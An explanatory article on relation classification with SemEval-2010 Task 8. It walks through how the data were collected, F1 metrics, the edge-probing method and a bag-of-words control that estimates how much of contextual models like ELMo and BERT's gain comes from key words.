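# Bag-of-words controls in relation classification: how much of a contextual model's gain comes from key words

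## Relation classification and the question behind the control

Relation classification is the task of choosing, from a fixed list, the relation that a sentence expresses between two marked words or phrases, called spans. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the spans are "burst" and "pressure", and the right choice is Cause-Effect, with the pressure as the cause. *SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues, 2010) released 10,717 labelled sentences, including this one, as a common test for automatic classifiers.

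A program can reach the right label in two ways. It can spot the word "caused", which rarely appears in sentences about containers or collections, and answer Cause-Effect from that word alone. Or it can use the grammar to work out which noun is the cause and which is the effect. The verb is passive, so its subject names the effect and the phrase after "by" names the cause. The benchmark records only the label, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the program used.

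Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) brought this question to language models in *What Do You Learn from Context?*. They found that a network with access to the whole sentence did far better on this benchmark than a classifier that saw only the two spans. They then ran the bag-of-words control, which gave the weaker classifier an unordered list of the sentence's words, and this made up more than 70% of the difference.

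### Labels with a direction

Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook chapter *Information Extraction* describes the usual setting, in which a program first finds the people, firms and places in a text, then decides which relation, if any, holds between each pair. From a news story about air fares, it might extract the fact that Tim Wagner is a spokesman for American Airlines and add him to a database of who works for whom. Relation classification is the second step alone, where the program is given the marked spans and predicts only the label.

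The SemEval list has nine relations, including Component-Whole ("My apartment has a large kitchen") and Product-Producer ("a factory manufactures suits"), plus a tenth label, Other, for anything that fits none of the nine. Each of the nine also has a direction. The spans are called e1 and e2 in the order they appear in the sentence, and their order in the label's brackets shows which role each one has. *Classifying Relations by Ranking with Convolutional Neural Networks* (dos Santos, Xiang and Zhou, 2015) gives an example of each direction. A war that "resulted in other collateral imperial conquests" is labelled Cause-Effect(e1,e2) because the cause comes first, and the burst sentence is labelled Cause-Effect(e2,e1) because the effect comes first. Two directions for each of the nine relations, plus Other, make 19 labels.

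A classifier could learn even the direction of the relation from which words are present. "Caused" alone leaves open which span is the cause, but the burst sentence also contains "been" and "by", and a sentence with all three words is very probably a passive one with the effect first. It takes a rather contrived pair to mislead such a classifier, such as "The panic that caused the shortage soon passed" and "The panic that the shortage caused soon passed". These sentences have opposite labels but contain the same words, with the spans in the same order, and differ only in syntax.

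Word-spotting can also mislead. Hendrickx and colleagues looked at the 152 sentences that every system in the original competition got wrong. One of them contains the phrase "rudders are used by towboats". The correct label is Component-Whole, because a rudder is part of a boat, but the systems chose Instrument-Agency, the relation between a tool and its user. The error is understandable, since towboats do use rudders, and the organisers thought it was probably caused by the verb "use".

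### Precision, recall and F1

Papers on this benchmark report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For a given label, precision is the share of the classifier's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of sentences with that label that the classifier identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), here on a scale of 0 to 100.

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) points out that the harmonic mean of two numbers is closer to the lower one than their ordinary average is. Cause-Effect sentences make up 12.4% of the SemEval data, so a classifier that always answered Cause-Effect would have a recall of 100 and a precision of about 12 on that class, ignoring direction. The ordinary average of those is 56, but their harmonic mean, the F1, is 22.

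With several labels there is a further choice, which an invented case makes plain:

| Label | True cases | Times predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-Effect | 100 | 90 | 80 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 84.2 |
| Instrument-Agency | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

Macro F1 is the average of the last column, 58.8, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled counts (90 correct, 110 predictions, 140 true cases). It is higher, at 72.0, because most of those counts come from the common label.

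Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Opitz (2024) explains in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that some papers use the name for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. This formula gives 59.8 in the invented case, a harmless difference, but the two versions can differ by as much as 50 points. Opitz also shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when a classifier gives every item exactly one label and every label counts.

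The official SemEval score is a macro F1 that leaves out the Other class. Tenney and colleagues report a micro F1, from a classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each label. Their scores can be compared with one another, but not directly with those from the 2010 competition.

### Word vectors, probes and bags of words

A neural classifier represents each word as a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Older methods store one context-free vector for each vocabulary entry, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about savings. A contextual model, such as ELMo or BERT, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the rest of the sentence. The textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* reproduces a plot of BERT's vectors for "die" in many English and German sentences, where the singular of "dice", the English verb and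 the German article fall into separate clusters.

In the burst sentence, the context-free vector for "pressure" is the same as in any other sentence, including sentences about tyres. The contextual vector may carry a trace of the word "caused" from a few places to its left. It may also carry the information that the pressure was the cause. Nobody can tell from the numbers in the vector which of these it carries.

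Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's vectors as input. The model is frozen, meaning that training changes only the probe. For example, researchers might give the probe the vector for "brand" in "a global brand" and train it to answer "noun", and do the same for thousands of other words. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about word class that a small classifier can extract.

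For relation classification, Tenney and colleagues give the probe only the vectors of the two spans, so anything it learns about the other words must come from those vectors. This isolates what the model has encoded in the vectors, but it does not show what kind of information they contain. Training pushes the probe towards any pattern that predicts the label, and a faint trace of the word "caused" will predict it as well as a full representation of cause and effect.

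A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. Jurafsky and Martin describe a version that keeps the number of times each word occurs, and a simpler one that keeps only whether it occurs. The bag for the burst sentence holds "been", "burst", "by", "caused", "hammer", "has", "pressure", "the" and "water", once each. "Pressure has been caused by the water hammer burst" has the same bag, although it swaps cause and effect.

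Relation classifiers used bags of words long before contextual models. Jurafsky and Martin list the bag of words between the two names among the standard features for older classifiers. For American Airlines and Tim Wagner, that bag includes "spokesman", which is almost enough to identify the relation. Like "caused", "spokesman" is a key word because its presence makes one label much more likely.

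### The puzzle of 2019

Tenney and colleagues probed four contextual models (CoVe, ELMo, OpenAI's first GPT, and BERT) on tasks from tagging parts of speech to working out what pronouns refer to. To find out what context contributed, they compared each model with a lexical baseline, the same probe trained on context-free vectors of the spans.

ELMo's gains over its baseline were generally largest on tasks that mostly involved grammar. It improved by 15.4 points at labelling phrases and by 13.6 at naming the grammatical link between two words. The gains were smaller on tasks that seemed to require understanding meaning. One such task asks about properties of the people and things in an event, for example whether the pusher in "Mary pushed John" is aware of pushing. ELMo gained 4.7 points on one dataset of this kind and 1.0 on another. It showed no measurable gain on a second task, which asks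 who "they" are in sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". The gain for resolving references in ordinary text fell in between, at 8.7 points.

Relation classification was an exception to this pattern. Tenney and colleagues added it in a revision of the paper to look more closely at how the models capture semantic information, and they describe the benchmark as designed to require semantic reasoning. ELMo gained 22 points on it, more than on any other task in the set. GPT and BERT also gained over 20 points, but CoVe gained less than 10.

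The paper gives two reasons for the models' gains on this task. The lexical baselines did badly, which left a lot of room for improvement, and many of the relations are easy to recognise from key words (the paper's example is "caused"). This explanation is more modest than concluding that these models represent causes, origins and containers far better than awareness or reference, which would be strange.

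Either of these accounts could produce the same score. Suppose 80 of 100 test sentences contain a word that gives the label away. A program that only spots words gets those 80 right. A program that analyses every sentence correctly, but lacks the world knowledge to label 20 of them, also scores 80. The two programs can be told apart on sentences where word spotting and sentence analysis lead to different answers, such as the examples about the towboats or the panic and the shortage, but these sentences may barely affect the average over the whole test set.

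Newer language models are far more capable than ELMo and the first BERT. *Masked Language Models* lists BERT among the early transformer-based language models and reports that it was trained on about 3.3 billion words, compared with some 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for XLM-R, a later relative. But the same problem of inference applies to any model. If key words are enough to solve most of a test, a high score doesn't show whether the model relied on those words or on context.

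### What a cue-only control does

Researchers can resolve this by building a classifier that can take only one of the routes. They add the suspected cue, and no other new information, to a simple model, train it on the same sentences, and measure how much of the contextual model's gain it recovers.

Suppose the simple model scores 50 and the contextual model scores 80, a gain of 30 points. If adding the cue raises the simple model's score to 65, the cue is enough to produce half of that gain, and the other 15 points need another explanation.

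The lexical baseline is also a control of this kind, but for a different cue. "Honey" and "bottle" suggest Content-Container even without the words between them, and the baseline measures how accurate such guesses are. Adding a bag of words extends the control to the rest of the sentence. The classifier then has the identity of every word, but no information about how the words other than the two nouns are arranged.

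If a simple model given only the cue recovers nearly all of the gain, the gain is not evidence for anything beyond the cue, because the cue alone could have produced it. If the model recovers almost none, the result is less conclusive, because the cue may be irrelevant or the model may be too weak to use it.

The control does not show that the contextual model relies on the cue. ELMo might represent who did what to whom and so correctly classify the same sentences that a bag-of-words model does. The control primarily measures how much the benchmark's sentences reveal about the relation without word order. To find out whether a particular model relies on "caused", one has to change its input, for instance by replacing that word and checking whether the answer changes.

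## How the SemEval-2010 relation data were collected, and how far words alone go

How much these sentences reveal without word order depends on how they were collected. Hendrickx and colleagues chose nine relations, searched the web for sentences likely to express each one, and labelled the results, rather than labelling whatever relations appeared in running text. Some of the search words ended up as clues to the label.

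### The relations and their labels

The table gives the organisers' example of each relation. "Fit" is the percentage of the sentences collected for a relation that expressed it. "Agreement" is the percentage to which two annotators, working separately, gave the same label.

| Relation | Example | Sentences | Fit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-Effect | those cancers were caused by radiation exposures | 1,331 | 91.2% | 79.0% |
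| Component-Whole | my apartment has a large kitchen | 1,253 | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| Entity-Destination | the boy went to bed | 1,137 | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Entity-Origin | letters from foreign countries | 974 | 69.2% | 58.2% |
| Product-Producer | a factory manufactures suits | 948 | 66.3% | 84.8% |
| Member-Collection | there are many trees in the forest | 923 | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| Message-Topic | the lecture was about semantics | 895 | 74.4% | 72.4% |
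| Content-Container | a bottle full of honey was weighed | 732 | 59.3% | 95.8% |
| Instrument-Agency | phone operator | 660 | 60.8% | 65.0% |
| Other | The bottle carrier converts your bottle into a canteen | 1,864 | – | – |

Some of these relations are similar. The organisers deliberately included Content-Container, Component-Whole and Member-Collection together, and Entity-Origin alongside Entity-Destination, to find out whether classifiers could make such fine distinctions. The word "in" is not enough to distinguish Component-Whole from Content-Container. In the call for participation, *SemEval Task #8 (Semantic Relations)*, Nakov (2010) gives the example of macadamia nuts in a cake, which is Component-Whole, whereas a binder in a box is Content-Container.

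Hendrickx and colleagues explained in their 2009 plan for the task that including Other would force classifiers to find the boundary between each relation and "everything else". Labelling an Other sentence as Cause-Effect lowers precision on Cause-Effect, so these sentences affect the official score even though it excludes the F1 for Other.

Of the 10,717 sentences, 8,000 are for training and 2,717 for testing. In some relations, one direction is more common than the other. Among the 100 training sentences displayed on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the moving thing comes first in all 15 Entity-Destination sentences, as in "She poured flour into a flat metal pan", and the agent comes first in all four Instrument-Agency sentences. For relations like these, a classifier that picks the right relation will usually also get the direction right by choosing the more common one.

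### Searching by pattern

In the first round, the organisers collected about 1,200 sentences for each relation by searching the web for phrases with gaps, typically using one hundred to several hundred of these patterns per relation. Girju, Nakov and colleagues had used the same method for the benchmark's predecessor (*SemEval-2007 Task 04*, 2007). Their patterns for Content-Container included "* contains *", "* holds *" and "the * in the *", where each asterisk stands for any word.

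Every sentence found with a search pattern contains that pattern's words. With 1,200 sentences and a hundred patterns, each pattern accounts for 12 sentences on average. If the organisers divided the sentences at random, about nine would go into the training data and three into the test data. A classifier can learn the pattern's words from the nine and recognise them in the three. With 300 patterns, the average falls to four sentences, so the classifier has fewer examples of each pattern to learn from.

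The organisers anticipated this problem. In a 2009 poster, Hendrickx and colleagues promised to choose patterns so that systems "cannot simply learn to map patterns to relations". At that stage they planned several dozen patterns per relation, well below the final number. They also planned to withhold the patterns from participants, which the 2007 organisers had not done.

The organisers succeeded only in part. To find 1,200 sentences in a realistic time, they needed patterns that returned many results, and they admit that these patterns "invited certain homogeneity". Many of the Content-Container searches centred on obvious containers such as boxes and suitcases, and many Member-Collection sentences came from existing lists of collective nouns. The organisers mention this as a possible reason annotator agreement was around 10% higher than in 2007. They leave open how biased the whole sample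 is.

Some of the repetition is visible even in a hundred sentences. Two of the five Content-Container examples have something that "was in a box", and two of the Entity-Destination examples have someone putting "a million into" something. In another Entity-Destination example, wealth "is migrating into communities", and a separate set of training sentences on Hugging Face includes one about criminal operations that "are migrating into nearby countries". Such an odd phrase most likely appears twice because one search found both sentences.

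Individual words are also strongly tied to labels in the first sample. "Caused" occurs in nine sentences, all of them Cause-Effect. "Into" occurs in 11, ten of them Entity-Destination. "From" is weaker evidence because it stands between the two spans in seven Entity-Origin sentences, such as "I learned my recipe from a Cuban lady", and in five Cause-Effect sentences, including one about "radiation from the sun". The sample is one eightieth of the training data, so these proportions are rough.

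The 2007 competition is slightly reassuring. Its organisers gave participants the search query used to find each sentence, and three teams submitted results both with and without it. Using the query raised F1 by an average of 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. But the query's words were already in the sentence, so it added little new information. The 2007 queries also predicted the label less well than those in 2010. For each relation, 39% to 61% of the 2007 training sentences expressed it, compared with an average of about 75% of the candidates in 2010.

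### Near misses

The main protection against classifying relations by key words alone is the near miss, a sentence that matches the search pattern but does not express the relation. The organisers had aimed for about 90% of the sentences to express the relation, but they got more near misses than they expected.

Two annotators labelled every candidate in the second round. They chose from all nine relations and Other, so a sentence from a Content-Container search could end up with a different label. The organisers give two examples where this choice is delicate. "When I came, the apples were already put in the basket" is Content-Container because it describes where the apples are, while "Then, the apples were quickly put in the basket" is Entity-Destination because it describes their movement.

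Near misses make any single word less reliable. In the Hugging Face sample, "ingredient" appears under Entity-Origin, where synthetic rubber is "the main ingredient used for making" certain products, and under Other, where natron is "an ingredient for making a distinct color". Collective nouns are unreliable too. A "flight of swallows" and a "crush of candidates" are labeled Member-Collection, but the "rabble of the alleys" is labeled Other because alleys are not members of a rabble.

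This protection was weakest for Cause-Effect. Fewer than one in eleven of its candidates were near misses, so a classifier had few chances to learn that a causal word can appear in a sentence without a Cause-Effect relation. For Content-Container and Instrument-Agency, the proportion was about two in five.

The third round probably made words more reliable clues to the relation again. The organisers resolved the remaining disagreements where they could and removed the sentences they couldn't agree on. Sentences in which a familiar word plays an unusual role are presumably among the hardest to agree on, and so among the most likely to have been removed.

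### What the guidelines left out

In ordinary text, "caused" often appears where nobody is asserting that one thing caused another. The guidelines excluded most of these cases. A relation had to hold in the most plausible reading of the sentence, so the organisers did not allow annotations within the scope of a negation or a modal verb, as in their example "Smoking may/may not have caused cancer in this case."

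If such sentences had stayed in the data under the label Other, a classifier would have needed to use "not" as well as "caused". A bag of words contains both, but it does not show whether "not" applies to "caused" or to something else in the sentence. Without these sentences, this problem rarely arises. None of the nine sentences with "caused" in the sample denies the causal claim or hedges it with a modal verb.

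The organisers also excluded relations between nouns in separate clauses. In the invented sentence "The storm had passed when the leak caused a fire", with "storm" and "fire" as the spans, "caused" connects the fire to the leak, not to the storm. A bag-of-words classifier cannot detect this and would probably answer Cause-Effect. The nouns had to be closer together grammatically, for example in one simple clause or in a compound such as "phone operator". They also had to be common nouns, which ruled out names and pronouns.

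Marking a single pair in each sentence has a similar effect. If a program had to consider every pair of nouns, "caused" would be present for all of them, including those it didn't connect. In the benchmark, the marked pair is usually the one the search was meant to find.

This connection is looser in one sentence in the sample, which begins "Canine flea infestation is caused by fleas" but has the adjacent words "flea" and "infestation" as its spans. The relation is still Cause-Effect, but the cause comes first, whereas the effect comes first in the other seven sentences with "caused by". A classifier that had learned the direction from those seven would get it wrong here.

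### Agreement between annotators

Agreement between annotators ranged from 58.2% for Entity-Origin to 95.8% for Content-Container. The organisers did not correct these figures for chance agreement, which they considered hard to estimate for sentences chosen in advance. The figures are not necessarily a ceiling on a classifier's score, though one could argue that a program can't be more accurate than the people who supplied the answers.

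These agreement figures are not a strict ceiling on system performance, however. Girju and colleagues noted that the best system in 2007 reached an average accuracy of 76.3%, although the annotators had at first agreed on only 70.3% of cases. The annotators then discussed every disagreement and revised their definitions, so the final labels were more consistent than the first ones. The 2010 agreement figures also come from before the final round. The winning system had an F1 of 89.6 on Cause-Effect, where initial agreement was 79.0%. F1 and agreement are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to show that systems can exceed initial agreement.

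Low agreement is still a reason to expect some arbitrary labels. The organisers found it hard to separate an origin from a cause, and "radiation from the sun" could reasonably be either. A few labels look like mistakes. In one training sentence on Hugging Face, a father "was a member of the new party", but the party is labelled as the member and the father as the collection. A perfect score on data like this would be suspicious, and a difference of a point or two between good systems may have little to do with understanding.

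### Classifiers that use only words

Ten teams entered the 2010 competition. The organisers supplied a baseline, a Naive Bayes classifier that treats each word as separate evidence about the label. It scored 33.04 F1 with 1,000 training sentences and 57.52 with all 8,000, while random guessing scores about 6. Two of the submitted systems finished below the baseline.

It is unclear which words this baseline used. Hendrickx and colleagues write in the text that it relied on "words in the sentential context only", which suggests the whole sentence, but their table of systems lists its input as "local context of 2 words only". If the table is right, the classifier missed "caused" whenever the word fell outside that small window, and its score is weak evidence of what a full bag of words can do.

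A classifier that uses the full bag of words can do much better. *Task-Oriented Learning of Word Embeddings for Semantic Relation Classification* (Hashimoto, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2015) reports an F1 of 76.5 for a bag-of-words support vector machine. Hashimoto and colleagues ran this experiment themselves, using the standard LIBLINEAR software package. It was not a competition entry, although their table lists it directly above the 2010 winner, which is also a support vector machine. This kind of support vector machine learns how strongly each word counts for or against each label, adjusting all the weights together to separate the labels.

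The features record whether a word is present, covering the two nouns and the words before, between and after them. Hashimoto and colleagues do not specify whether "caused" between the nouns counts as the same feature as "caused" before them. If the features were separate, the classifier had some information about position and was not quite a pure bag of words. Either way, its score would have placed it fourth in 2010.

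The winning system, from the University of Texas at Dallas, scored 82.19. It also used the surrounding words, but added parts of speech, grammatical links, paraphrases and several databases of word meanings. It beat the organisers' baseline by almost 25 points and the bag-of-words support vector machine by less than six. Both of these classifiers use only words, but comparing the winner with the weaker one would overstate how much the added features contributed.

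Doubling the training data from 4,000 to 8,000 sentences raised the baseline's score by 6.6 points and the winner's by 2.3, so with still more sentences the word-only classifier would probably have closed some of the gap. A classifier that uses only words learns nothing about "mallet" until the word appears in training, while a system with access to WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, can treat a mallet like other tools in its training data.

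Hashimoto and colleagues also tested which parts of the sentence mattered to their own neural classifier. They repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the training data and tested it on the remaining tenth:

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| The two nouns | 61.8 |
| Words between the nouns, order ignored | 68.2 |
| Short word sequences between the nouns | 70.2 |
| The nouns and the sequences between them | 81.1 |
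| The same, plus words before and after | 82.2 |

The nouns alone score well, and adding them to the word sequences between them raises the score by 11 points, so the two must provide quite different information. Local word order adds only two points, at least when the classifier doesn't have the nouns. However, these scores reflect more than the benchmark's own words, because the classifier started from word vectors trained on Wikipedia to predict the words between pairs of nouns, which is excellent preparation for this task.

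Renslow and Neumann (2018), in *LIGHTREL at SemEval-2018 Task 7*, reached 79.78 on the SemEval-2010 test data with another simple linear classifier. It used the two nouns and the words between them, without any grammatical analysis. It also used each word's position in the sequence, pretrained vectors and groups of similar words, so it was more than a bag of words. They report that most of the best results on the benchmark at the time were between 83 and 85, and that the highest was 88.0.

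### Where words are enough and where they are not

The scores behind these averages differ widely between relations. The organisers published each system's scores on its best and worst relation, which for many systems were Cause-Effect and Instrument-Agency. None of the runs below used words alone, but the first two used little besides words and grammar.

| 2010 run | Main information used | All relations | Cause-Effect | Instrument-Agency |
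|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt, basic | Words, parts of speech, grammatical path | 60.5 | 80.7 | 31.1 |
| East China Normal, run 1 | Word stems, parts of speech, syntactic patterns | 60.1 | 79.7 | 32.2 |
| East China Normal, run 4 | The same, plus WordNet | 74.8 | 84.6 | 61.4 |
| Texas at Dallas | Words, grammar, several databases | 82.2 | 89.6 | 68.5 |

The most useful comparison is between the two runs from East China Normal University. The later run added WordNet information about what kind of thing a noun refers to and what that thing is part of. This raised the score by 29 points on Instrument-Agency but by only five on Cause-Effect, where the earlier run already did well.

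This is because Cause-Effect sentences usually contain a word that signals the relation. Hashimoto and colleagues found that the single words that counted most towards this relation, with the cause first, were "resulted", "caused", "generated", "cause" and "causes". Instrument-Agency has no such vocabulary. In the Hugging Face sample, an accomplice killing someone "with a coat hanger" is Instrument-Agency, but a wheel "with its snout-engaging pins" is Component-Whole. Both use "with", so telling them apart requires knowing that an accomplice can wield a hanger and that pins are parts of a wheel.

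The organisers' baseline did worst on Instrument-Agency, with an F1 of 28.0, possibly in part because this is the smallest of the nine classes. Product-Producer was generally the second hardest relation, even though it has more examples than Member-Collection, which was among the easiest. Annotators agreed on 84.8% of Product-Producer candidates, so the concept is reasonably clear, but the wording varies. The 13 Product-Producer sentences in the sample express production with 12 different words, including "knit", "published", "builder" and "discovered".

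The baseline scored highest on Member-Collection, at 75.1, so its unpublished score on Cause-Effect can be no higher. The lists of collective nouns may explain the Member-Collection score, if the classifier's input included the nouns themselves. "Flight" and "crush" are unusual words for a group, but a classifier trained on examples containing them can identify the relation mostly from those words.

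Sometimes the nouns and the words around them are both misleading. In 2010, every system misclassified a sentence about a bottle carrier that converts a bottle into a canteen. Some labelled it Content-Container, which the organisers attributed to the two nouns, and others labelled it Entity-Destination because of "into". The correct label was Other, since the bottle neither goes into the canteen nor travels to it.

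## The control step by step: lexical baseline, added bag of words, contextual model

Tenney and colleagues ran the control by training the same probe design on three inputs. They compared the lexical baseline and the contextual version with an augmented baseline, which receives the context-free vectors of the two nouns and a bag of words for the whole sentence. The training sentences and labels are the same for all three, so a difference in score should come from the input.

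### The probe

Tenney and colleagues call their method edge probing because it treats the relation between two spans as a labelled edge in a graph. The probe takes one vector for each word and the positions of the two spans, which are "burst" and "pressure" in the burst sentence. It returns a probability for each of the 19 labels.

Vectors from different models have different lengths, from 300 numbers for the simplest to 2,048 for one version of BERT-large. The probe therefore begins by projecting each one down to 256 numbers:

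uᵢ = Aₖvᵢ + bₖ

Here vᵢ is the vector of word i, Aₖ is a matrix and bₖ is a list of offsets. The index k is 1 for words in the first span and 2 for words in the second. Each span has its own matrix, so the probe can extract one kind of information from "burst" and another from "pressure". ELMo's vectors and those of its context-free baseline layer both have 1,024 numbers, so the probe is the same size in both cases and ELMo's gain can't come from a larger classifier.

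A span may contain several words, so the next step combines their vectors into one. The probe gives each word a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum:

zᵢ = wₖ · uᵢ

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

rₖ = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ

If a span has two words with scores of 0 and 1.1, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. This operation is called attention pooling, and the scores are learned in training. "Burst" and "pressure" are single words, so in ELMo each has a weight of 1 and pooling changes nothing. BERT and GPT split some words into pieces, such as "pinea" and "pples". When that happens, even a one-word span needs pooling.

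Both sums include only the words inside the span. Tenney and colleagues built the probe with AllenNLP, a language-processing library whose *self_attentive_span_extractor* works this way. It scores every word in the text but normalises the scores within each span, so words outside the span don't affect the weights.

Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors end to end, which makes 512 numbers, and passes them through a small two-layer network (MLP below, for multilayer perceptron):

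h = MLP([r₁, r₂])

P(label ℓ) = σ(Wh + c)ℓ

σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. W is another matrix, with one row per label, and c is another list of offsets, one per label. Training adjusts the probe to lower a penalty called binary cross-entropy. For one sentence, the penalty is −log P for the correct label plus −log(1 − P) for each of the other 18.

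Most classifiers with a fixed list of labels use a softmax here, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tenney and colleagues chose separate sigmoids so that they could analyse each label independently. The probe can therefore give a sentence two labels, or none, although every SemEval sentence has exactly one. This makes their micro F1 close to accuracy but not identical.

The contextual model stays frozen. With ELMo, training also adjusts how much each layer counts, but it doesn't change the layers themselves. The benchmark has no standard development set, so Tenney and colleagues set aside part of the training data to decide when to stop training. *Edge Probing*, jiant's guide to rerunning these experiments, gives the split as 6,851 sentences for training, 1,149 for development and 2,717 for testing. It also corrects several entries in the paper's table of dataset sizes.

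The probe trains on 32 sentences per step, and the software checks its score on the development set every 1,000 steps, or after nearly five passes through the SemEval training sentences. The software halves the learning rate after five checks without improvement and stops training after 20. This much training on fewer than 7,000 sentences gives the probe ample opportunity to learn the regularities in the data.

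### What reaches the probe

The lexical baseline for ELMo uses vectors from the model's bottom layer, which builds a vector for each word from its letters. The baselines for BERT and GPT use the models' stored vectors for word pieces. CoVe, a model trained to translate English into German, has no such layer of its own, so its baseline uses GloVe, a set of context-free vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

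"Caused" is outside both spans, so the baseline doesn't use its vector. Replacing the word with "prevented" would leave all 19 probabilities unchanged. The baseline can learn only that a burst and a pressure, in that order, tend to go with certain labels.

ELMo has two further layers, which process the sentence in both directions. From left to right, the network processes "caused by water hammer" before it reaches "pressure". From right to left, it processes everything from "pressure" back to "has" before it reaches "burst". ELMo is trained to predict neighbouring words, so it learns to retain information about the words it has just processed, and traces of "caused" can therefore get into the vectors of both nouns.

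The probe receives a mixture of the three layers:

vᵢ = γ(s₀x₀ᵢ + s₁x₁ᵢ + s₂x₂ᵢ)

Here x₀ᵢ is the context-free vector from the baseline, x₁ᵢ and x₂ᵢ come from the contextual layers, and training sets γ and the three weights for each task. If s₁ and s₂ were close to zero, the contextual version would reduce to the baseline. The contextual version therefore contains the baseline's information, and the comparison measures what the upper layers add.

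GPT reads only from left to right. Its vector for "burst" depends only on "The burst", so any trace of "caused" has to be in the vector for "pressure". Words after the second noun cannot affect either vector. GPT still does better than ELMo on this benchmark, so those later words can't be essential to a good score. Hashimoto and colleagues similarly found that words outside the stretch between the nouns added only about one point.

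### Scores with and without context

Tenney and colleagues tested two ways of passing BERT and GPT representations to the probe. In the table, "joined" means the probe received the top layer together with the context-free vector, and "mixed" means it received a weighted sum of all the layers, as with ELMo. The last column gives the gain as a percentage of the difference between the baseline score and 100.

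| Model | Layers | Lexical baseline | Contextual | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | joined | 51.0 | 60.6 | 9.6 | 20% |
| ELMo | mixed | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |
| GPT | joined | 58.2 | 81.3 | 23.1 | 55% |
| GPT | mixed | 58.2 | 81.0 | 22.8 | 55% |
| BERT-base | joined | 57.4 | 78.3 | 20.9 | 49% |
| BERT-base | mixed | 57.4 | 82.0 | 24.6 | 58% |
| BERT-large | joined | 56.2 | 77.6 | 21.4 | 49% |
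| BERT-large | mixed | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |

ELMo's baseline scores 55.7 in the paper, 44.3 points short of a perfect score, and the contextual layers add 22.1 points, half of that gap. The conference poster by Tenney and colleagues gives the baseline as 58, but its figures for the full model (78) and the gain (22.1) are consistent only with 55.7. The 58 may be a copying error, since GPT's baseline rounds to 58.

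With the two nouns alone, the probe scores between 51 and 58 points, depending on the vectors, with GloVe lowest. Tenney and colleagues suggest that ELMo and GPT may benefit on some tasks from building words out of letters or word pieces, which gives the probe information about how a word is formed. That could help here too, since the shared ending of "builder" and "manufacturer" suggests a producer.

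The choice of layers matters about as much as the choice of model. BERT-large gains 4.8 points when the probe can draw on all its layers. The paper attributes this to the most relevant information being in the middle of the network, and says the top layers may be too specialised for the model's original task of predicting words. With the joined method, BERT-large scores slightly below ELMo.

The paper reports a 95% confidence interval of half a point or less either way for this task, which looks too narrow. For a simple percentage near 78, measured on 2,717 sentences, the interval would be about 1.6 points either way. BERT-large's 0.4-point lead over BERT-base could easily be chance, but the gains over the baselines are far too large to be chance.

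### Adding the bag of words

Tenney and colleagues added the bag to test whether key words could explain much of ELMo's gain. In terms of the equations, the simplest version gives the final network a third input, b:

h = MLP([r₁, r₂, b])

The paper gives the result as a share of the headroom, the gap between a contextual model and its lexical baseline:

share of headroom = (baseline with bag − baseline) / (contextual model − baseline)

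The share of the gain attributed to key words is 0 if the bag of words adds nothing to the baseline's score and 1 if it raises that score to the contextual model's. The share can exceed 1, because a simple classifier with a bag of words can beat a contextual model.

ELMo beats the lexical baseline by 22.1 points, and Tenney and colleagues report that adding the bag of words closed "more than 70%" of that gap. Seventy per cent of the gap is 15.5 points, so the augmented baseline must have scored above about 71.2, less than 6.6 points behind ELMo. The true share is probably below 80%, since Tenney and colleagues could otherwise have reported a more striking number. If so, the augmented baseline scored at most 73.4.

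ELMo's gain is roughly 600 more correct answers out of 2,717 sentences. Adding the bag of words to the baseline accounts for at least 420 of those, leaving fewer than 180. These conversions are rough because micro F1 is not quite accuracy here. They are also net figures, so the augmented baseline may well have been right on some sentences that ELMo got wrong.

The remaining gain is at most 6.6 points. This is not negligible, since 6.6 points would remove 23% of the errors of an augmented baseline that scored 71.2. But it is not much more than the 4.8 points that BERT-large gained from a different choice of layers, so a gain of this size could depend a good deal on how the researchers extract representations from the model.

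CoVe, a contextual model, scored only 60.6, even though its vectors come from a network that has processed the entire sentence. A context-free classifier with a list of words beat it by more than ten points. ELMo's better context-free vectors might account for 4.7 of these points, the difference between the two baselines. The rest of the gap suggests that CoVe's vectors for the two nouns retain much less about the surrounding words than a plain list does, at least in a form that this probe can use.

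The hypothesis was about key words, but the experiment adds every word in the sentence, presumably including the two nouns. The bag contains "caused", which is a key word in the ordinary sense, but also "by", "into" and "with". Some of the recovered points may come from combinations of common words, such as "been" with "by", which help identify the direction of a relation. Isolating key words would require a smaller bag, for example one built from the hundred words most strongly associated with a label, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

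### The same feature on other tasks

A footnote in the paper reports the same experiment on the other tasks. The bag of words captured 20 to 50% of the headroom for entity typing, depending on the model, and much smaller fractions for the rest. Entity typing means deciding whether a name such as "Disney" refers to an organisation, a person, a place or something else.

The percentages for entity typing make the effect look larger than it is. ELMo gains 3.5 points on that task, so 20 to 50% of its gain would be 0.7 to 1.8 points. BERT-large gains 4.7 points, so the same range would be 0.9 to 2.4 points. On the SemEval benchmark, the bag of words added at least 15.5 points.

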